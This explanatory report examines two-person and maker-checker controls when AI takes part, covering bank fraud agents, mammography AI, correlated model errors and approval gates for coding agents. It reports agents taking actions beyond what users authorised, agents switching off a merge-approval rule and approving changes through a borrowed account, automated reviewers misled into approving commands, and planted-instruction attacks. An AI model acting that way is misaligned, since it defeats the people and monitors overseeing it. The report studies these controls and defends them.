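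British and EU rules on customer payments generally require two proofs of identity from one customer, not approval from two people, although the wording can sound similar. The customer must provide two of three things: something they know, something they have and a physical characteristic such as a fingerprint. According to Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), none of these rules explicitly provides for authentication by anything other than a human. The law firm suggests that a customer could authenticate first and then give a shopping agent a token limited in time and scope. Some companies instead offer agents a prepaid wallet, which caps the loss without any second approval.

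Freshfields also points out that an agent may legitimately make many payments in quick succession. Many fraud-monitoring systems raise an alert when an account does this, because thieves often do it too. If a bank relaxes these alerts for agents, it weakens one of the later checks that might catch a hijacked agent.

American regulators have given banks the most discretion. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* recounts that in April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on model risk management, and that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies left banks to choose suitable controls under their broader risk management, and said they would ask for information about banks' use of AI. GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, argues that a model may propose an action but must never be the source of the authority to carry it out. Sprung has a commercial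 interest in the subject, including a pending patent on a system for authorizing agents' actions.

None of these positions recognizes an agent as a maker or checker, and none clearly rules it out. The FSB's suggestion that people carry out agents' payments comes closest to setting a limit. It is compatible with an agent preparing a payment, which resembles the maker's job, but hard to reconcile with an agent releasing one.

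### A bank where an agent proposes and people approve

The clearest example with figures concerns fraud controls rather than payments. The Financial Stability Board's draft includes a case study of a large international bank that built an agent to look for new kinds of fraud and propose rules for detecting them. The agent works continuously, but the bank's fraud analysts must approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped create or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The bank's fraud losses were more than 20% lower in the first half of its 2026 financial year than in the same period a year earlier.

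This is maker-checker with an agent as the maker and analysts as the checkers. Having the analysts check rules is sensible because a single bad rule could block thousands of legitimate cards or let a type of fraud through. Checking one rule carefully is a better use of their time than glancing at thousands of payments. However, the figures do not show how much the analysts contribute. The FSB does not say how many rules they rejected or corrected, and losses may have fallen partly for other reasons, such as a change in what criminals were trying.

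The FSB also describes a regional bank that uses generative AI to help employees who approve loans to small businesses. The software extracts financial data and drafts a credit proposal. This cut the time needed for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. Approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material. In tests, the system matched manual reviewers at finding inconsistencies and possible signs of fraud.

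The system extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy. If that is the share of figures it got right, a proposal with 20 figures could contain several wrong ones. The person approving the loan would have to check the figures against the borrower's own accounts, which would reduce the time saved. Otherwise both the proposal and the approval would be based on the same wrong figures, as with the misread fields at Citibank.

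A faster maker also leaves more work for the checker. One insurer described in the draft receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary assessments. Its AI now writes a first version of each assessment in about 45 seconds, where staff used to take one to three days, and underwriters review it. If a proper review took five minutes, 4,000 assessments would need about 16 hours of reviewing every working day. A bank that gave the maker's job to an agent without adding checkers would put the remaining person under pressure to approve requests without reviewing them properly.

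The FSB suggests investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. But an accurate agent also produces long runs of approvals. If one in 1,000 of an agent's payments is wrong, a perfect checker who reviews 500 a month will have nothing to reject in about 61% of months. In those months, the checker's approval record is the same as that of someone who approves every payment without reading it.

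To tell them apart, the bank can plant errors in dummy payments that can never leave the bank, as a hospital can with simulated orders. Besides mistyped amounts, the dummies should include forged instructions that only a call-back would expose, and correct forms paired with a wrong outgoing wire, since all three approvers at Citibank missed that error.

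## Whether AI makes two checks less independent

The three people who approved Citibank's $894 million transfer all misunderstood the same screen, and no AI had advised them. AI advice might have corrected their mistake or led all three to make a different one. The four positions on AI's role disagree most about which is more likely. If people who share an AI's advice also share its errors, that is a good reason to keep AI out of the check, but if its errors differ from a person's, that is a good reason to let it advise and perhaps approve.

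### Two people watching one automated aid

Psychologists tested shared advice long before language models existed. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a target centered while watching a map and gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but the map and gauges were always right.

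The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. In six other cases the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six. They did this even though they estimated the aid's accuracy at about 82%, when it was 94%. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

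In a second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, all with the aid. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties.

The pairs and the students working alone did not differ significantly. Across both groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two students each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, the pair would miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six.

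Training helped a little. Students warned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no clear difference, and neither did displaying "Verify" next to each one. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal article on these results, reports that the warning did not reduce missed events.

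A parallel experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center, which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 2001, used trained pilots instead of students. The crews also showed automation bias, but according to Skitka, the simulation had no pilots working alone for comparison.

These experiments show that a second person adds little protection when both people watch the same aid. They do not prove that the aid made the pairs err together, because no pair worked without it. The co-pilots also had sums to do, and may have relied on their partners as the nurses in the medication trial did. A fairer test of a two-person rule would have each person record an answer separately, with and without the advice.

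### When shared advice is still worth having

Two people can become less independent when they use AI advice and still catch more errors between them, if the advice is good enough. The mammogram experiment by Taib and colleagues gives an idea of how good it has to be. Based on its figures, two radiologists would both miss the same 8.4% of the cancers the AI fails to flag if they worked without it, and 37.2% if they used it, assuming their misses are otherwise unrelated.

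Suppose that the AI flags 90% of cancers, and that two radiologists working without it would miss 8.4% of cancers, whether or not the AI would have flagged them. With the AI, they miss 37.2% of the cancers it doesn't flag, which is 3.7% of all cancers. Their overall miss rate stays at 8.4% if the flags reduce their miss rate for flagged cancers from 8.4% to 5.2%. That seems achievable, since the AI marks where the tumor is.

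If the AI flags only 80% of cancers, the two radiologists miss 7.4% of all cancers among the unflagged ones alone. To do as well as they would without the AI, they could then miss no more than 1.2% of the flagged cancers. A fairly small drop in the AI's accuracy can therefore turn useful advice into harmful advice, and an organization that has not measured how often its AI misses things can't tell whether the advice is helping or harming.

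### Advice before or after a first judgment

The German breast cancer screening program provides evidence on the timing of advice given to pairs. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study that followed about 462,000 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used AI software. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

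Before the radiologist read the mammograms, the software tagged 59% of these women's mammograms as normal in the worklist. It displayed nothing at first for the 1.5% that it scored as most suspicious. If the radiologist then called one of those mammograms normal, the software showed an alert that marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

The late alerts worked well. They appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their assessment for 1,077 of these women, so they evidently did not follow the alerts automatically. The changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one cancer for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the other radiologist might have caught some.

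The early tags are harder to judge. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram with a "normal" tag and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. Among 154,891 mammograms tagged normal in the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers, or 13 per 100,000. The software had also assessed the comparison group's mammograms, which both radiologists read without the AI viewer. Among the 107,164 it classed as normal, they found 25 cancers, or 23 per 100,000.

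This could mean the tags led radiologists to overlook some cancers. But chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, and radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the software, sometimes after seeing the tag. Both groups also sent about 5% of these women to a consensus conference, which does not suggest that radiologists using AI had become careless.

PRAIM's researchers argue that late alerts limit automation bias, but no group in the study saw the alerts first. A direct test would give the same radiologists the same advice, in random order, either before or after they record a judgment. Until there are good experiments like this, the main argument for late advice is that it can't influence the first judgment.

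A bank could copy the late alerts by warning a finance manager about a supplier's new account number only after the manager chooses "pay", because a manager who chooses "hold" would not need the warning.

### When AI replaces one of two radiologists

An AI can be independent of a radiologist only if the radiologist judges without its help. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to combine AI with radiologists, distinguishes between using AI as an independent second reader, using it to sort mammograms for single or double reading, and showing its marks to both radiologists.

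In MASAI, the Swedish trial by Gommers and colleagues, AI both sorted mammograms and assisted the radiologists who read them. Only mammograms with the highest score, 10, went to two radiologists, so for most women the AI replaced the second radiologist and advised the remaining one.

Two other studies more directly tested replacing one reader with AI. Lehnen and colleagues explain that radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD read mammograms without seeing the AI's results, so researchers could compare two radiologists with one radiologist plus the AI. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past NHS mammograms, and 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases.

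In the table, MASAI's detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, its interim recall rates from *Augmentation or erosion?*, and the ScreenTrustCAD figures from Eisemann and colleagues.

| Study | What the AI did | Cancers found | Women recalled | Radiologists' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Replaced the second radiologist for most women and assisted the others | 6.4 per 1,000 with AI, 5.0 without | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without | 44% less reading |
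| PRAIM | Assisted one or both radiologists | 6.7 per 1,000 with AI, 5.7 without | 3.7% with AI, 3.8% without | Still two readings of each mammogram |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaced one radiologist | 4% more with AI | 4% fewer with AI | One reading instead of two |
| NHS study | Replaced the second radiologist | No worse with AI, within a 5% margin | False alarms no worse, within a 5% margin | Less work overall |

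Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. In PRAIM, radiologists using AI support found one more cancer per 1,000 women, but 0.6 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, a growth confined to the milk ducts that may never cause harm. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was small enough to be due to chance. PRAIM was also not randomized, although its researchers adjusted for which radiologists chose to use the software and for its predictions.

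Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, are a better test because they include the cancers that screening missed. PRAIM's researchers are still following women to count them. In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI. Fewer interval cancers were invasive (75 against 89), and fewer had grown beyond two centimeters or spread further (38 against 48).

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as an established reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. What the trial did establish is that AI support does not raise their number by more than 20%, the limit its researchers had set in advance. For a hospital that is short of radiologists, that may be enough.

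### Whether the AI misses the same cancers

A good overall result does not show how far the AI's misses overlap with the radiologists'. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives better evidence because it separates the cancers that radiologists found at screening from interval cancers, which appeared later. The AI gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but only 44.5% of the interval cancers. Its misses clearly overlap with the radiologists', but it also picked out nearly half of the cancers that screening had not found.

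Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a tumor may be invisible at screening or may not have formed yet. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, by Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), radiologists looked again at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases they could see no sign of cancer even in hindsight, so a second radiologist would have had little chance of catching those cancers either. In the other 37, the first radiologists might have missed something.

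Those figures are for the newer of two software versions. The older one gave its highest score to only 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, but to 45.0% of the interval cancers. The newer version was more accurate, but as a third check after two radiologists it would therefore have added almost nothing over the older one. It might still be a better replacement for the second radiologist, because one radiologist working alone would miss some of the cancers that two found.

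British results also suggest that AI and people differ. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026) reports that the AI in the NHS research detected 25% of the interval cancers. A third expert had to settle disagreements more often when a radiologist was paired with the AI than when two radiologists were paired. We would expect independent checkers to disagree more, but a checker that raises many false alarms also disagrees often.

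### Why other checks may turn out differently

Unlike a tumor on a scan, a fraudulent payment can be designed to get past a particular reviewer. Suppose a finance manager and an AI each miss 20% of the possible ways to disguise such a payment, and their blind spots are unrelated, so that 4% of the disguises get past both. A clerk's honest mistakes will only occasionally take one of those forms. But an insider who has worked with the manager for years, and can test disguises on a copy of the same AI, may find one that works and use it every time. Reducing the overlap between the two reviewers' blind spots makes such a disguise take longer to find, but doesn't guarantee that the insider won't find one.

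The screening software was also trained on unusually good data. Vara's developers used more than two million images, with labels from radiologists' reports and annotations and from biopsies, and used later screenings to confirm which images were normal. Biopsies and later screenings can reveal a radiologist's mistakes, so the AI could learn to find cancers that people overlook. General-purpose language models learn largely from text that people have written and may pick up the writers' mistakes. Banks usually have no test comparable to a biopsy for payments that nobody questioned.

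Even specialized software performs differently from place to place. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* puts the average accuracy of screening AI at about 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but calculates that it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. The review therefore says that each screening program must test the software locally. Britain will soon have more evidence, because a trial called EDITH is about to start recruiting patients, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*. A company that wants a general-purpose model to check invoices has even more reason to test it, because results on mammograms are weak evidence of how it will do on invoices.

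Finally, screening has a good way to settle disagreements. If radiologists in Germany are still worried after a consensus conference, the woman has an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. An AI's warning is much less useful if a finance manager can dismiss it with a click. The closest equivalent to a biopsy is a call-back to the customer, and a bank could require one whenever the manager's decision differs from the AI's.

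### Whether two AI checkers are two checks

An organization with too few people might have a second AI check the first, perhaps using a model from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using 71 models on one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another set of about 12,000. When two models were both wrong on the first set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second set they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

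Buying the second model from a different company helps only a little. On the first set, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. Some of the effect of accuracy may be an artifact, because if the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared error.

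These figures can't go directly into the formula for two checks. A checker that can only approve or reject has just one way to be wrong, so what matters is how often both models are wrong about the same case. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring this by having 20 models rate how well résumés fitted jobs and comparing the ratings with a person's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the person's ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Rating résumés is subjective, though, so some of those differences may have been the person's mistakes.

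To see how much overlap can matter, suppose an organization plants 1,000 errors in old code changes and runs two AI reviewers on all of them. Each reviewer misses 100, so each catches 90% of the errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. For two models, each 90% accurate, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. When both models are equally accurate, k equals r, the correlation between their errors.

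| Errors both reviewers miss | Errors the pair catches | c_obs | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 60 | 940 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 900 | 1.00 | 1 |

In the last row, the second reviewer catches no errors that the first missed, although it would still score 90% if tested alone, as in the other rows. When the reviewers share 60 misses, the organization would do better with a weaker second reviewer that misses 200 errors, if those misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's. That pair would miss only 20.

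Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. With it, they found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method.

An AI reviewer can also favor the work of models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

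Kim and colleagues explain that an AI judge can make two checks less independent because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself. An AI reviewer may therefore be least likely to catch the mistakes of an agent built on a similar model, which is a good reason not to let Copilot give the only approval for changes its own agent wrote.

Both studies tested older models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. If the trend has continued, the best models now share more of their errors, but they also make fewer. Two reviewers that each miss 1% of errors, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.8, together miss 0.8%. This is slightly better than two reviewers that each miss 10% and whose misses are independent, which together miss 1%. But in the more accurate pair, adding the second reviewer reduces misses only from 1% to 0.8%.

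An organization can measure the overlap by running both models on the same planted errors. It can compare its human and automated approvers of agents' commands the same way. Very accurate models need a large test. If each model misses ten of 1,000 planted errors and their misses are unrelated, they should both miss the same error in only about one such test in ten. Two or three shared misses would be strong evidence that the models share a blind spot.

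Two models count as only one check against an administrator who controls both, even if the models have no blind spots in common. A large payment therefore also needs an approval outside that administrator's control.

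## What approval gates for AI agents have shown

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested whether people and an automated check would stop the same dangerous commands. The people stopped about one in seven. This weakens the case for keeping a person at the approval step, but nobody in the test acted as a second checker, and most approval gates don't have one.

### How a gate works

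Suppose an engineer asks Claude Code to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent finds several on the team's server and prepares a command to delete them. In manual mode, the software shows the engineer the command and runs it only if the engineer approves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes manual approval as the original default for running commands and changing files.

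In auto mode, a second AI model approves or blocks actions in the engineer's place. Fixed rules first let through actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the engineer can undo. The second model judges most other actions. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It would block this deletion, because the engineer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent then receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the job.

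The second model sees the engineer's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that the agent can't persuade the model to approve a command. When its engineers left in the explanations and the output of earlier commands, the model did worse at catching actions that users had not authorized. This is another reason to doubt AWS's advice to show reviewers an agent's reasoning, although people may respond to that reasoning differently than a model does.

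OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can act freely inside an isolated area called a sandbox but needs approval to reach anything outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends approval requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. The reviewer can look things up before it decides. The setting gives the main agent no extra permissions.

### One person and a machine

In manual mode, the engineer who asked for the work also approves the command, as with the Kiro agent's default approval prompt. In auto mode, a model approves it instead. Neither mode is a two-person rule, because no second person has to approve the command.

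Oversight by one person is also common later, when an agent's work is ready to be added to a project. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) analyzed 25,264 pull requests by agents in 2,361 popular projects. A single developer usually reviewed or modified the agent's work, and several people took part much less often.

A rule that requires a colleague's approval can be met with only one person involved, or none. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London financial software startup where Manji is the technical lead. The startup required someone other than a change's author to approve it. In the first half of October 2026, all 263 changes that its staff and their agents merged into the main version of the product met this rule. For 71 of them, the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions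 and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

Software that counts the people responsible for each account would have accepted all 71, because it would have found two people for each, an author and Manji. The borrowed logins at Bangladesh Bank exposed the same gap, although Manji had lent the account willingly. A few days before this period, agents had also switched the rule off to merge individual changes.

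### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they have to approve many mostly harmless actions.

Uninformed approval is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that few people read or understand permission screens when installing an app, and that people tend to accept consent notices that look familiar.

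A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because most of the prompts are probably harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a typical sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them inside its sandbox. An automated reviewer, which does not get tired, approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%.

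Users' settings are better evidence. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or allowed a shell command to run without further approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that in 80 of them the user had approved everything in advance.

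Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle approval requests from AI agents. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so actual review may be less careful than these figures suggest. One practitioner complained that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

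### People and an automated check on the same commands

For its experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

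The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 that a person had approved, and people blocked six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | Auto mode stopped it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
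| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone. Two people who each stopped 13.6% of commands and missed them independently would together have stopped about 25%, far fewer than the automated check did.

The person added so little mainly because people stopped so few commands, rather than because they missed the same ones as auto mode. The correlation between their misses, calculated from the formula for two checks, was only about 0.09. With no correlation, a person would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, and the two checks together would have stopped 90.5% overall. If people had been attentive enough to stop half of those 116, the overall figure would have been 94.5%.

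Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Two people working independently, each stopping 5%, would together stop about 10%. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. Still, a drop this large fits what the practitioners reported about themselves.

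The experiment is weaker evidence about second checkers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command wiped out the files, and nobody had told them that catching dangerous commands was their job. When a colleague asks an engineer to approve the deletion of a customer database, the engineer knows that their job is to check the request and that the log will carry their name. They would probably do better than 13.6%, but being told to check does not guarantee attention. In the medication trial, second nurses knew they were there to check, and adding them still cut missed errors by only about a third.

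The experiment also didn't measure how many harmless commands each side would have stopped, so someone who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured this for auto mode in March, when the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The company sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run longer without interruption, so an independent repeat with real colleagues would be valuable.

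### Flagged sessions from real work

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use during May and June 2026. A model graded sessions for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

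These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, so they are not accident rates for all sessions. Hypothetically, if the system flagged 1% of all manual sessions and 3% of all auto mode sessions, serious harm would have turned up in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher rate, the reverse of the order among flagged sessions.

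Users also chose which mode to work in. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that an engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on production systems and verifies each step by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions include more of the dangerous work, so they could have more serious accidents even if manual approval were the better check.

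### Actions that look reasonable

The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous. Auto mode is worse at catching actions that look reasonable but go further than the user intended. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 such actions from its staff's real sessions, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as permission. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic found some of the 52 actions because an employee had refused them, so an attentive person may stop actions that auto mode would let through.

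Codex's reviewer has similar limits. It caught 90.3% of the overeager actions that OpenAI invented to test it. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers misled it into approving some commands.

An independent test produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on routine maintenance tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete outdated experiment files. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not say so. When the agents proposed actions outside the permitted limits, Claude Code's automated check approved 54% of them, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%.

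Of the 143 actions outside the limits, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The automated checks could not apply these unstated rules, and using a stronger model did not reliably help. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the checks approved only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. In 384 new runs with that sentence in the request from the start, the agents proposed no actions outside the limits.

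The best argument for having a person approve an agent's actions is that the user knows whose files they meant. But after 50 approval prompts, the user can easily miss another person's name in a command. Limits written down before the agent starts are more reliable, and two people can agree on them.

### A check that trusts its user

These automated checks do little to stop a dishonest insider, because the user is the one who grants permission. In Claude Code's auto mode, a user can clear many blocks by naming the action and its target. Auto mode never approves sending secrets to an outside destination, but the user can switch to another mode or run the command themselves. Codex's reviewer also approves some risky actions if the user explicitly asked for them.

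Auto mode protects an engineer from the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect the company from an engineer who tells the agent to delete incriminating logs.

Auto mode does much better against outsiders who try to hijack the agent. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's then-latest models in auto mode.

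### From asking by default to checking by default

According to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it available to all users in July. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic's current user guide, *Permission modes*, lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organizations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode.

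If Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the blocked action does not go ahead. This uses people's attention better than constant prompts because it interrupts the user only after repeated signs of trouble, but the person deciding is still the one who wants the job finished.

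Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems. This is consistent with the experiment, which showed that people catch little when they click through prompts but did not show how much they catch when they read carefully. A company can add rules that force a prompt for chosen commands even in auto mode, so it doesn't have to rely on engineers remembering to switch modes.

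Other developers also give customers ways to avoid approvals. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to frequent prompts was often an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over.

When Copilot proposes a change on GitHub, the project's automated jobs, such as tests, normally wait until a person clicks a button to run them. These jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets, so running code that nobody has read is risky. In March 2026, GitHub gave administrators the option to let the jobs run immediately, which gives Copilot faster feedback (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*). Approval is still required by default. A project that skips it and also counts Copilot's own approvals would remove human checks at two points.

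### Prompts that people read

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. A plan describes the whole job before the agent starts, when changing it is easy, whereas refusing a single action delays a job already under way.

To reject a plan, the user chooses to keep planning and tells the agent what to change. People can't ask for changes to a plan they haven't read, so the 39% rejection rate is good evidence that they pay attention. Many of the rejections are probably about features or style rather than danger.

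Approval prompts for single commands often contain too little information for a person to judge whether the command is safe. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line. In the study of damaged files, 31 of the 290 reports involved prompts that did not make clear what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script it runs could do almost anything.

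People do much better with a few prompts in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 60% of these seven, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The comparison is rough because the actions in Yan's study were much milder, such as buying travel insurance for $12.

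Approval varied greatly with what the action would do. Only 21% of these participants let the assistant announce publicly that the user was traveling, but 88% let it call the airport to confirm the flight. Salerno and colleagues found a similar pattern among software practitioners, 76.6% of whom said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect.

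In Yan's experiment, reducing the number of prompts did not help people stop more excessive actions. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left ten for people to judge, including all seven excessive ones. This group stopped 54% of the excessive actions, no better than the group that judged everything. A third group first wrote standing rules for actions such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions that those rules sent back to them. Writing the rules may have made them feel already protected.

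Reducing the number of prompts probably matters more when there are hundreds of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) used a model of a reviewer who tires to show that sending more actions to a person can make an agent less safe. Anthropic's rates illustrate the effect. If ten of 200 prompts are dangerous and a tired reviewer stops 5% of those, the reviewer would catch half a dangerous command on average. If a filter passes on only 20 prompts, including seven of the dangerous ones, a fresh reviewer who stops 17% would catch about 1.2. That is more than twice as many but still very few, so the prompts themselves also have to improve.

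Finished work also gets more human attention than single commands. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without any review fell from over 50% early in the study period to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for pull requests by people. These figures don't measure how careful the reviews were. A bad command may also have caused damage before the review takes place.

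An organization that wants a second person to approve an agent's work would therefore do better to start with the plan than with individual commands. The approver should see the original request and a plan that names exactly what the agent may change, such as one engineer's files in the test system. An automated check can then compare every command with those limits, which is where it did best in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The agent should still stop for approval before a few actions, such as deleting a customer database, because it may not follow the approved plan.
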